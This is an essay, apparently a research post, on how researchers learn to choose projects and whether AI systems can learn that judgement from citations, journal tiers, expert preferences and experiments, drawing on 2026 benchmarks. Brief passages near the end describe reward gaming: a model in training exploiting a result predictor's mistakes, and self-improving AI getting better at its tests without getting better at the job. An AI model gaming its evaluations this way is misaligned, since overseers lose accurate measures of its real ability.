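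Choosing research projects does not meet the requirement for rapid feedback. A productive researcher gets twenty or thirty project outcomes in a decade, while chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice and learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

It is less clear whether choosing projects offers reliable cues to learn from. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment, despite the luck involved, because good bets pay off in the long run. If choosing projects is like poker, a researcher could learn it with enough feedback, but if it is like picking stocks, no amount of feedback would help. The experts in Wen's test did no better than chance, which could happen in either case. However, a language model trained on earlier pairs of ideas predicted most of the results correctly, so there do seem to be cues to learn.

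Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are usually expert at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Kahneman is particularly interested in people who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but whose feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They tend to become overconfident because they are so often right about the short term. Confidence also depends heavily on how consistent the evidence is, so a lot of weak, repetitive evidence can make people too sure of themselves. A student who has heard the same objection from one adviser fifty times is at risk of this kind of overconfidence.

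One of their examples of fractionated expertise resembles research. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed, yet unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced, because that also depends on what other investors already believe. Similarly, a researcher with excellent tactical taste may know that a method will work, but to choose it as a project, she must also judge whether other people have overlooked it and whether they would care about the result.

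### What experiments and critics can say about a project

The opposing view is that small results and critiques directly help researchers choose projects. Kanke observes that researchers often exercise taste by running a small experiment and using the result to decide whether a direction deserves a larger study.

Suppose the student thinks her data filter will work only if three things are true: bad examples harm the model, a filter can find them, and the benefit persists in larger models. She gives each a 60% chance, independently of the others, which gives the project a 22% chance of working. She then spends two days measuring how much bad examples harm the model. A good result would raise her estimate for that assumption to 90% and for the project to 32%. A bad result would lower them to 10% and about 4%.

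On average, this two-day test gives her about 0.1 bits of information on whether the project would work. That isn't much less than the 0.15 bits she might get about the quality of an idea from a six-month project, and she gets it while she can still choose another project.

If she has five such candidates, she can test one assumption of each in two weeks. At least one will almost certainly pass, and choosing it raises her chance of success from 22% to 32%. The results may also be useful for later projects on training data, which all depend on whether bad examples do harm.

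The student gets feedback on her judgement of a project within days if she predicts the result of each test and then works out why she was wrong. If she runs five tests before each project and does two projects a year, she will have 100 test results in a decade, compared with 20 project outcomes. If she only notes which projects passed, someone who believes that feedback on strategic taste is sparse could fairly reply that she has tested her projects without getting any better at choosing them.

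A pilot experiment may not reveal whether a project's benefit will persist in larger models, or whether anyone needs another filter. Critics can raise both questions on the day a researcher has the idea. In a premortem, a method Klein devised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. A group of eight would give her eight lists of objections to the project itself before she had spent any time on it. Because they write before anyone speaks, their errors should also be less alike.

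Experts can also pass on cues to people who don't have their experience. Klein's colleagues interviewed the intensive care nurses, who at first couldn't explain how they recognised infections, and drew up a list of signs from particular cases. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults. The interviewers later confirmed the signs at another hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. An adviser who explains why he expects a project to fail is also passing on cues, though his explanation has usually been checked less.

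Kahneman and Klein also believe that fire commanders learn from fires they only imagine. They write that an experienced commander has probably imagined many more fires than he has fought, over years of thinking and talking about firefighting. If so, a student should also learn something from a project they planned, argued about and dropped. But the student has seen few projects through to the end, and so has less experience to draw on when imagining an outcome than a commander who has fought many fires.

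### Does tactical taste turn into strategic taste?

There is no direct evidence that this feedback helps researchers choose projects. Nobody appears to have trained researchers to make better decisions about experiments and then tested whether they chose better projects.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most detailed test of tactical taste, can't show whether people who are good at experiments also choose problems well, because nobody in the study chose a problem. It defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but measures only how well people and AI systems do the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts fixed problems and had an AI system write the code for their experiments. They acknowledge that picking problems could improve more slowly than the skills they measured.

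Habits learned from small experiments might help researchers choose projects. In the study, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. A researcher with this habit would probably be suspicious of a published method that beat its rival by 1% in one run, and wouldn't build a six-month project on it.

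An influential theory of transfer predicts this partial overlap. According to Hogarth and colleagues, Edward Thorndike argued in 1903 that learning carries over between two settings to the extent that they have identical elements. Choosing a project and debugging a training run both depend on knowing how models behave, how noisy results are and how long things take. Choosing a project also depends on knowing what other groups are doing and what the field will need in three years, which debugging doesn't require.

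Nanda thinks that getting better at one part of taste often helps with the others, but also that taste often translates poorly from one field to another. Both could be true because parts of the same field share concepts and knowledge of what usually works, which a newcomer from another field lacks.

The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. The experts in Wen's test averaged nearly 19 papers each, so they must have seen many small results, yet they couldn't tell which of two ideas would perform better. In the NeurIPS survey, area chairs, who are generally more senior than ordinary reviewers, were no better than them at predicting whether their own papers would be accepted. Both tests measured something narrower than choosing a good project, and neither compared people with more and less tactical taste. Still, if tactical experience greatly improved strategic judgement, these tests would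 probably have shown some sign of it.

A proper experiment would be large but feasible. Half the participants would spend several months predicting the results of experiments and seeing the answers. Everyone would then judge proposals for projects that other people had already finished, including failures, without knowing the results. The study would need about 1,500 judgements from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% accuracy. Fifty people in each half could supply these by judging thirty proposals each, but the study would need more judgements because those by the same person, or of the same proposal, are correlated.

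### What is left after the discounts

Without such an experiment, the share of feedback that helps in choosing projects is a matter of judgement. The assumptions in the next table are meant to be moderate. The table includes 5% of small results, which is about four to twelve pilot experiments a year. For critics, the assumption is that one comment in ten is about the project as a whole, and that a quarter of those are new to her. For other people's projects, the table includes only the roughly 15% she had formed an opinion on before she knew the result. These are mainly her colleagues' projects, papers she reviewed, and ideas she had already written down herself.

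| Source | Pieces in ten years | About choosing projects (assumed) | Not repeats (assumed) | Pieces left | Accuracy (assumed) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own project outcomes | 20–30 | All | All | 20–30 | 90% | 11–16 |
| Her own smaller results | 700–2,500 | 5% | Half | 18–63 | 70% | 2–7 |
| Advisers, reviewers and audiences | 720–2,920 | 10% | A quarter | 18–73 | 70% | 2–9 |
| Other people's projects | 890–2,120 | 15% | Half | 67–159 | 70% | 8–19 |

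Before the discounts, the other sources supplied over a hundred times as many pieces of feedback as her own project outcomes. After the discounts, they supply 12 to 35 bits, which is between one and just over two times as much information as her outcomes supply. On these assumptions, project outcomes provide at most half of the information a researcher gets about choosing projects, though counting every piece of feedback equally would greatly exaggerate how much the other sources add.

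The result depends heavily on how accurate the other sources are. At 55% accuracy they supply only 1 or 2 bits, so nearly all the useful feedback comes from her own projects. At 80% they supply 28 to 82 bits. The result also depends on how accurate outcomes are. If each outcome carries 0.15 bits because she can't tell a bad idea from bad execution, her own projects supply only 3 to 4.5 bits, and the other sources, at 70% accuracy, supply four to eight times as much.

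For learning a single general rule, shared bias matters more than the number of bits. The 102 to 295 pieces left from the other sources are worth only 9 or 10 independent ones if all their errors have a correlation of 0.1. If each of the three sources has its own bias, so that errors are correlated only within a source, the pieces are worth 22 to 27. That is about as many as her own projects, although each piece is less reliable. An experiment and an adviser are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two advisers.

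The assumption she could most easily change is that she forms an opinion on only 15% of the projects she reads or hears about before learning how they turned out. If she did so for half of them, other people's projects would supply at most 26 to 63 bits, instead of 8 to 19. The true gain would be smaller, because most of the additional projects would be published successes. To get any of this gain, she would have to write down her guess after reading only the title.

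## What happens when AI systems are trained on the same kinds of feedback?

A student gets experimental results, criticism and news of other people's projects together, so nobody can tell which taught her to choose better projects. With an AI system, researchers can supply one kind of feedback, withhold the rest and test what the system learned. Two studies from 2026 did this with records of other people's work, one using citations and the other journal decisions. Several newer benchmarks test how well AI systems make tactical and strategic decisions, but companies rarely reveal what feedback those systems received in training.

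### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could learn from citations which research has the most impact. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the 2.1 million posted to arXiv by the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. Without this matching, a model could have scored well just by picking the older paper, which had had longer to collect citations.

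For each pair, the model read the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It made several attempts at each pair, and training made the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. In one example, a trained model correctly chose a new reinforcement learning algorithm over a method for generating training instructions, partly because optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than data pipelines, which change often. A student could apply the same rule when choosing between an optimiser and a data filter.

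Tong and colleagues tested their judges on 1,000 other pairs of papers. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, built on an open model with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% before training to 82.7% after. The researchers then gave it tests that differed from its training.

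| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from before 2025 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers published in 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge did just as well on papers from 2025, which weren't in its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised which papers became famous. It also improved on pairs linked to the same professor, so it probably wasn't just recognising work from well-known labs. Learning carried over less well between fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, while the version trained on every field reached 81.2%.

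However, general training seems to provide much of the same knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, and in computer science it scored 87.5% to the trained judge's 83.5%. GPT-5.4 might have memorized how some of the older papers fared, but its training data probably also included a lot about which research mattered and why.

These results show that a model can learn, from labels alone, patterns in the published record that help predict a paper's impact. They don't show that the judge could pick a good project in advance, because abstracts usually reveal that the work succeeded. Tong and colleagues also call citations an imperfect form of feedback, partly because some influential papers are ignored for years.

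### Rewarding ideas that the judge likes

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train another model to propose ideas. They gave this model a highly cited paper from 2025 and had it write several follow-up ideas. The judge compared each pair of ideas, and an idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. If there were eight ideas, one that won five of its seven comparisons would get a reward of 0.71. The model received this reward within moments, while a person would need months to try the idea.

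Three commercial language models voted on whether the model's ideas had more potential after training than before. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting paper was newer than any in its training data.

Much of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge not trained on citation data, the resulting model still won 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% on newer papers. Both models may have learned partly to write proposals that language models rate highly. Nobody carried out the ideas, so their real quality is unknown. Carrying them out could remove their advantage, as it did in the study Kanke describes.

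### Labels from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on where papers were published. In management research, they sorted 19 journals into four tiers of prestige and turned each article into a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. A model then had to predict the pitch's tier. The researchers tested models and people on 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, all from articles published after June 2025.

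| Who judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same editors, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best model trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The editors' vote covers only the 89 pitches with a clear winner, with about three votes per pitch. Larger panels probably wouldn't have helped much, since the junior researchers had about 21 votes per pitch and did no better.

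The best model was small and had learned from only 4,479 examples. At the high estimate from earlier, 212 of other people's projects a year, a researcher would see that many in 21 years. Senior editors have therefore probably seen a comparable number of papers, but they did much worse than the model. One likely reason is that editors know which journal they are reading, so they rarely have to guess a paper's tier. The model had to predict the tier of every example before getting the answer, which is the habit Olah and Nanda recommend to people. The model had also been trained on an enormous amount of other text beforehand.

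The 31.1% understates the leading models' ability. Six of the 11 put no pitches in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in one tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on these pairs before training and 84.3% afterwards. The leading models could already rank pitches fairly well, and much of what training added was knowledge of where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

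The models in the table learned from labels, but Gong and colleagues also trained one with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. It reasoned in words before each answer and reached only 40.3%. They suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.5 did no better when it reasoned at length than when it answered immediately.

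Rewards can also carry less information than labels. With four equally likely tiers, a label carries 2 bits, while a reward that only marks a random guess as right or wrong carries about 0.8 bits. With two options, "wrong" reveals the right answer, so a reward carries as much information as a label. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning worked well for the citation judge, which chose between two papers.

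### Would this work for machine learning?

The management result may not carry over to machine learning. Machine learning has no hierarchy of journals to provide four tiers of labels, and its main conferences accept or reject papers in decisions that depend heavily on who the reviewers are. But models can learn from noisy labels if there are enough of them. The management editors also barely agreed on tiers, yet models learned from journals' decisions.

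Changing standards are a bigger problem. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. The version trained on older papers put too many pitches in the top tier, apparently because journals have since become more selective. Machine learning changes faster than management research, so its records probably go out of date sooner.

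A machine learning idea also has to work. A management pitch may be interesting because of its research question, but nobody can tell from a pitch for a data filter whether the filter will improve a large model. Journal decisions also share the publication bias of other records, because every pitch came from a finished, published project. The trained model learned to tell top-tier papers from lower-tier ones, which is a different skill from telling good projects from ones that researchers should have dropped.

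### Predicting what researchers prefer

Advisers and colleagues can judge proposals that nobody has tried, so their assessments are closer to the decision a student faces. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems could predict such assessments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

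At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others shared that preference only 53% of the time. The rate rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussions. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

Baig and colleagues built their test from 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time, comparing scores from different people because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

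The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and most others did about as well as chance. Noise in the researchers' preferences explains little of the disagreement. The calculation used for conference reviewers implies that two researchers who agree on 77% of pairs are each right about 87% of the time, and that Fable 5 is right about 64% of the time if it agrees with one of them on 60%.

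Part of Fable 5's weakness came from misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on this anyway. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Even 69% is below the estimate for people.

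Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the models often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student makes the same mistake if she predicts her adviser's answers only from the fact that he rejects filtering projects.

A model can learn more from a few preferences if it first learns what makes research good. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with quantum computing researchers in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. Their system scores a proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. During training, a "teacher" model that can see what happened later diagnoses the system's mistakes and rewrites its scoring rules. The system keeps a new rule only if it also improves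 predictions on other proposals. Fan and colleagues then used 15 comparisons from each researcher to adjust the weight of each criterion and add rules where needed.

The adjusted systems captured sharp differences in taste between researchers, some of whom preferred opposite proposals from the same pair. When two experts disagree, no AI system can agree with both. A low agreement score may therefore mean that a system has poor taste, or only that its taste differs from that of the person who supplied the labels.

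### Experiments with a measured score

Experiments give feedback much faster than citations do, and that feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. TasteVal uses eight machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. A separate AI system runs the experiments, and the planner, who can be a person or an AI system, sees each score before choosing the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor.

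Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computation a planner needed to reach a given score. If the best human expert needed 40 hours of computation and an AI system needed 20, the system's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4 from 2023 had a multiplier of 0.03. At least two experts tried each task and only the best attempt counted, so Opus 5.5 beat a fairly demanding standard. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

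Unlike the best experts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed to measure chance variation. Neither people nor models invented a component new to the literature. Of the experts' final solutions, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed one substantially.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scores in four of the tasks. The planner was told that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts didn't try this version and might have struggled too.

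Hiding the score is the most direct test of how much these systems depend on quick feedback, but it removes feedback only while they are working, so it can't show which feedback taught them to plan experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement may be a by-product of general progress, because companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill.

### Choosing the next step

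Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test comparing its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. The test used sessions from early 2026 in which the researchers worked with Anthropic's coding agent on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

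The models had an advantage, because Anthropic had picked moments at which the person chose badly. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If that figure also applies to Mythos Preview, over two thirds of a researcher's choices would have to be wrong turns for the model to beat them more than half the time, and few researchers choose that badly. An AI system could still help by suggesting alternatives, provided that the researcher can tell which ones to follow.

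Other evidence suggests that quick experiments don't guarantee good choices. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked each for five small follow-up experiments. The models predicted which experiments would pass a threshold and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. Other AI systems then ran nearly all of the 415 experiments, with a limit of 45 minutes each, and a panel of AI auditors judged the results.

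The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did. But Kanke found no evidence that a model's first choice was better than the experiment it had written down first. Models may tend to write their best idea first, in which case ranking would add little. The study covers only seven papers, so it could have missed a modest benefit from ranking, but it did include recent models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5).

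### Good designs for the wrong questions

SnyderBench, from political science, is one of the few benchmarks that test tactical and strategic taste together. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, then asked them to propose studies of American politics. Each proposal needed an important question and a design that could answer it. Doctoral candidates and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which.

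The graders decided which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about American politics. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the models released since January 2026 have beaten his more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events happen to separate similar groups much as a randomised trial would. Most of them still lost to Snyder on the value of their questions.

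The human graders didn't agree consistently on which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful idea in their field. Still, random disagreement should push a model's success rate towards 50%, so it can't explain why the models mostly lost. Snyder's questions were also hard to beat, because Hall and Myers took them from highly cited papers and didn't include the ones he had dropped.

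Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found nearly the opposite pattern in computer science. They let AI agents read papers published up to the end of 2025, then compared the agents' proposals, more than 90,000 in all, with papers that people published in 2026. Even human papers rarely share the same idea, so the researchers used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of this level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

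The agents matched human papers far more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the concrete approach or research plan. This doesn't fit the idea that AI systems are good at tactics and bad at strategy, because choosing a problem is a strategic decision. But some agents had been assigned a topic, which made the problem and the reason easier to match. The six models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better on approaches.

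An AI system could score badly on this test by having good ideas that nobody else has had. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which ones humans had written. Proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weak rather than good ideas that people had missed. But the experts didn't know how the projects would turn out, so a few of these proposals could have been excellent.

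### Is AI stronger where feedback is faster?

AI systems appear to do better where feedback is faster. They beat experts when they can see a score after each experiment, but fall short of researchers when they choose between untested proposals. However, the tests also measure success differently. TasteVal uses measured results, *TASTE* uses agreement with people, and *IdeaTaste* uses resemblance to later papers. A system could seem worse at strategic decisions only because the tests of those decisions use a noisier or less suitable measure.

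A fairer comparison is between tactical and strategic decisions with similar yardsticks.

| Yardstick | Tactical decisions | Strategic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Measured results or citations | Opus 5.5 reached experts' scores with about 43% of the computation | A trained judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of pairs |
| Opinions of people or AI graders | Models from 2026 usually beat Snyder's designs | Most models lost to Snyder on questions, and Fable 5 agreed with safety researchers on 60% of pairs |
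| Resemblance to later papers | Agents seldom matched concrete approaches | Agents matched problems and motivations more often |

AI systems do well on strategic judgement when they are judged by citations, and poorly when they are judged by researchers' opinions of new proposals. This may be partly because a finished paper's abstract contains more clues than an untested proposal. But there is some evidence that AI systems can judge untested ideas too, since the language model that Wen and colleagues trained predicted most benchmark results correctly when experts couldn't.

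In SnyderBench, most of the newer models did better on design than on questions even though the same graders compared the same proposals with the same papers, so the standard of comparison isn't the whole explanation. The speed of feedback doesn't explain the difference well either, because political scientists can wait months or years to hear whether a design convinced reviewers. A likelier explanation is that textbooks and published criticism describe what makes a design convincing, whereas few people write down why one question matters more than another.

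Results from newer models are still inconclusive. SnyderBench includes models up to Fable 5.2, and most models still lose on questions. But the newest models with published *TASTE* scores are from the summer of 2026, and the newest model in Anthropic's test is from April, so both could understate what current systems can do. TasteVal's best score is from October.

Slow feedback is also less of a problem for a learner that can use old records. A student who publishes a paper may wait five years to see whether people cite it, but Tong and colleagues could give a model the citations of papers from many earlier years at once. The delay matters only for unrecorded decisions, such as which projects researchers considered and turned down, or for recent changes in what works. To test the effect of speed better, researchers would train one copy of a model on quick experimental results and another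 on an equal number of old project outcomes, including failures. Each copy would then choose among new projects, and the researchers would carry out all of them, including those the copies rejected.

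## What does the fuller count imply for training AI researchers?

If researchers learn taste from critics, small experiments and other people's projects as well as from the results of their own projects, their success is weaker evidence that an AI system could learn taste from a few dozen rewards. But a company can try to give an AI system each of these kinds of feedback, and much of it already exists in writing.

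After the earlier discounts, a researcher gets 20 to 30 project outcomes in ten years, and 102 to 295 other pieces of feedback that help her choose projects. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much feedback as a person, the low end of Patel's range in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If people learned only from outcomes, the model would need up to 30,000 projects of its own. If they learned from both outcomes and other feedback, it would need 122,000 to 325,000 pieces of feedback. The larger number would be easier to reach, because most of the feedback could come from work people have already done. Tong and colleagues built over 700,000 pairs of papers for their citation judge alone. At the top of Patel's range, however, the model would need over a hundred million pieces, and arXiv holds only a few million papers.

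### Which feedback is on record?

Papers are the easiest source to collect, and a model can learn more from each one than a person usually does. Researchers rarely judge a project before they know its result, but a company can hide the result of every paper and have the model predict it. The company can't do this with unpublished projects, so the model will see the same surplus of successes that misleads students. Public reviews help a little, since ICLR also publishes reviews of papers it rejected.

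Labs that train models keep experiment logs but share few of them. The logs also tend to list settings and scores but omit what the researcher expected and why she ran the experiment. Kwa's journal includes both, but few researchers keep one like it. Coding agents may make such records more common, because when a student tells an agent what to test and why, the transcript contains her reason, the code and the result. Anthropic has already searched such sessions for moments when its researchers made a wrong choice.

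Hardly anyone records conversations with advisers, although doing so would be cheap. If fifty senior researchers at a company each met five junior colleagues every week, and made four judgements per meeting, they would make 46,000 judgements in a 46-week working year. If one in ten concerned a project as a whole, that would be 4,600. People might say less if they were recorded, though. In *You can't skip exploration*, Sourbut (2025) suggests that AI systems could also learn from lab notes and interviews with experts. He warns that taste is often implicit or proprietary, and that people usually learn more from trying research than from reading or talking about it. Klein's colleagues did draw out what the intensive care nurses knew, but only by working through particular cases.

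Abandoned ideas leave the least trace, because a researcher may consider and drop one in a minute without telling anybody. AI systems can test some of these ideas instead of dropping them, as in Kanke's study, where they ran nearly all the experiments that models proposed. A company can also keep a complete record of the failures in research by AI systems. Small failures, which people seldom publish, could therefore become one of the cheapest kinds of feedback for a model, though failures of six-month projects that need thousands of processors will stay expensive.

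### Ten experiments or a thousand

Sourbut describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be most informative. In his account, research output depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. However clever a researcher is, she needs experience with experiments to choose them well.

Soon after publishing the essay, Sourbut discussed this online with Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better AI systems that speed it up further. Sourbut objected that nobody gets better at chemistry by playing with computer chips. Davidson replied that an intelligence explosion needs only experience of AI research. He agreed that gathering data would be a bottleneck, but he didn't expect long delays because he thought AI systems could gather more in under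 a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime.

Sourbut answered that more data needn't mean more of the relevant experience, which comes from direct or indirect contact with experiments at the frontier of a field. Davidson accepted that such experience should count for more, but pointed out that human experts are short of it too. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance by one step, a human expert might experience ten of them, while AI copies that share what they learn would experience all 1,000. Sourbut conceded this, but noted that people also learn from each other's experiments, with some losses that are probably small within one company. He concluded that he and Davidson had much the same model with somewhat different parameters.

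The size of the AI copies' advantage depends heavily on how much the expert learns from experiments other than her own. If she learned nothing from the other 990, the copies would have 100 times her experience. If she heard about all of them and learned a hundredth as much from each as from one of her own, the advantage would fall to 50 times, and at a tenth as much it would fall to nine. She won't hear about all of them, and a student outside the big companies may hear about very few.

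The copies' experiments will also provide overlapping evidence about general rules, such as whether results from small models hold up in larger ones. If any two results have a correlation of 0.01 as evidence about such a rule, then 1,000 experiments provide as much evidence as 91 independent ones, and the expert's ten provide as much as about nine. The AI therefore gets about ten times as much evidence about the rule as the expert does.

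Even the full hundredfold advantage wouldn't make up for learning a thousand times less from each experiment. Davidson's case is therefore stronger if models become more sample-efficient. In the same discussion, he expected an intelligence explosion to go far enough to make them somewhat more sample-efficient than people.

### How fast taste goes out of date

Sourbut compares taste to capital, which loses value over time. Researchers get older or more distracted, and the frontier moves, so intuitions that used to be good stop working. He thinks taste declines slowly in steady fields and can decline very quickly in AI. If he is right, training a model on every old paper, log and interview would greatly improve its taste, but the improvement would soon begin to fade.

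Suppose what a researcher has learned loses half its value every three years. Ten years of experience would then be worth about 4.4 years of fresh experience, and her thirty project outcomes would be worth about 13. A fast-moving field therefore reduces the human count too, along with a senior researcher's advantage over a junior one.

For AI systems, the important quantity is the number of experiments per step of the frontier. If AI made research ten times faster, old records would lose half their value in under four months instead of three years. New experiments would replace them just as quickly if the company also ran ten times as many, but it might not have the hardware. If AI systems got ten times the progress out of the same number of experiments by choosing them better, each step would take 100 experiments instead of 1,000, and the systems would have less recent experience to draw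 on when choosing the next ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly research taste becomes outdated in machine learning, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Gong and colleagues' model kept about two thirds of its advantage over random guessing when it was trained on older management papers instead of newer ones. Tong and colleagues' citation judge did just as well on papers newer than its training data. Both results suggest that taste doesn't lose most of its value within months, but the models were predicting how people received finished papers, and knowledge of which experiments are worth running may become outdated faster.

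### Is the gap in sample efficiency real?

Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He thinks companies have improved their models mainly by giving them more and better data, with hundreds of human experts writing examples for each skill. He argues that billions of years of evolution don't account for the difference, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a trained model. Evolution also doesn't explain why a model that has finished its general training still needs so much data for each new skill, when an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

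He also argues that making models bigger won't close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to many training runs, gives a model's error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is error that no model can remove. With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without any increase in total error. That would let it train on about 8.5 times less data, since 1.82 to the power 1/0.28 is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far short of the thousands or millions that separate people from models.

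Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, takes the opposing view that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent years learning about objects, movement and other people. Teenagers, he writes, "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". The essay seems to predate Patel's, though a reader later raised Patel's scaling argument in the comments.

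As evidence, he describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple computer game so that players could no longer recognise its objects or tell which surfaces they could use. Adults took under two minutes to finish the original game but over twenty to finish the altered one, in which they moved around almost at random. Much of their apparent talent for learning new games came from what they already knew.

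Knoche thinks better algorithms could help, particularly ones that let a model practise in its own simulation of the world. Dreamer 4, an AI system that plays Minecraft, learned to simulate the game from recorded play and then practised inside the simulation. It found diamonds without playing the real game during training, and did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. Such methods usually need more computation for each real example.

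A real example in research may take six months, so training on predicted results could be worthwhile. A model that predicted the results of experiments would let another model practise choosing projects without anyone carrying them out. The predictor that Wen and colleagues trained is a modest step in this direction. But the model in training would also learn to choose projects that the predictor wrongly expected to succeed, and only real experiments would expose those mistakes.

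Patel is more convincing than Knoche on size. Knoche notes that the brain has about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest models, and that larger models need less data. But by the same formula, a model 15 times larger would still need about a quarter as much data. Knoche's stronger argument is about what people know before they start, which model size doesn't affect.

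### Practice and commentary

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that sample efficiency often doesn't matter, because a learner can't use data that don't exist. He argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that people have written plenty about most jobs but left few records of the steps in doing them. A model trained on that writing is like a chess program trained on commentary instead of games. AI systems improving themselves inside a company would also have only tests to judge their progress by, and could get better at the tests without getting better at the job.

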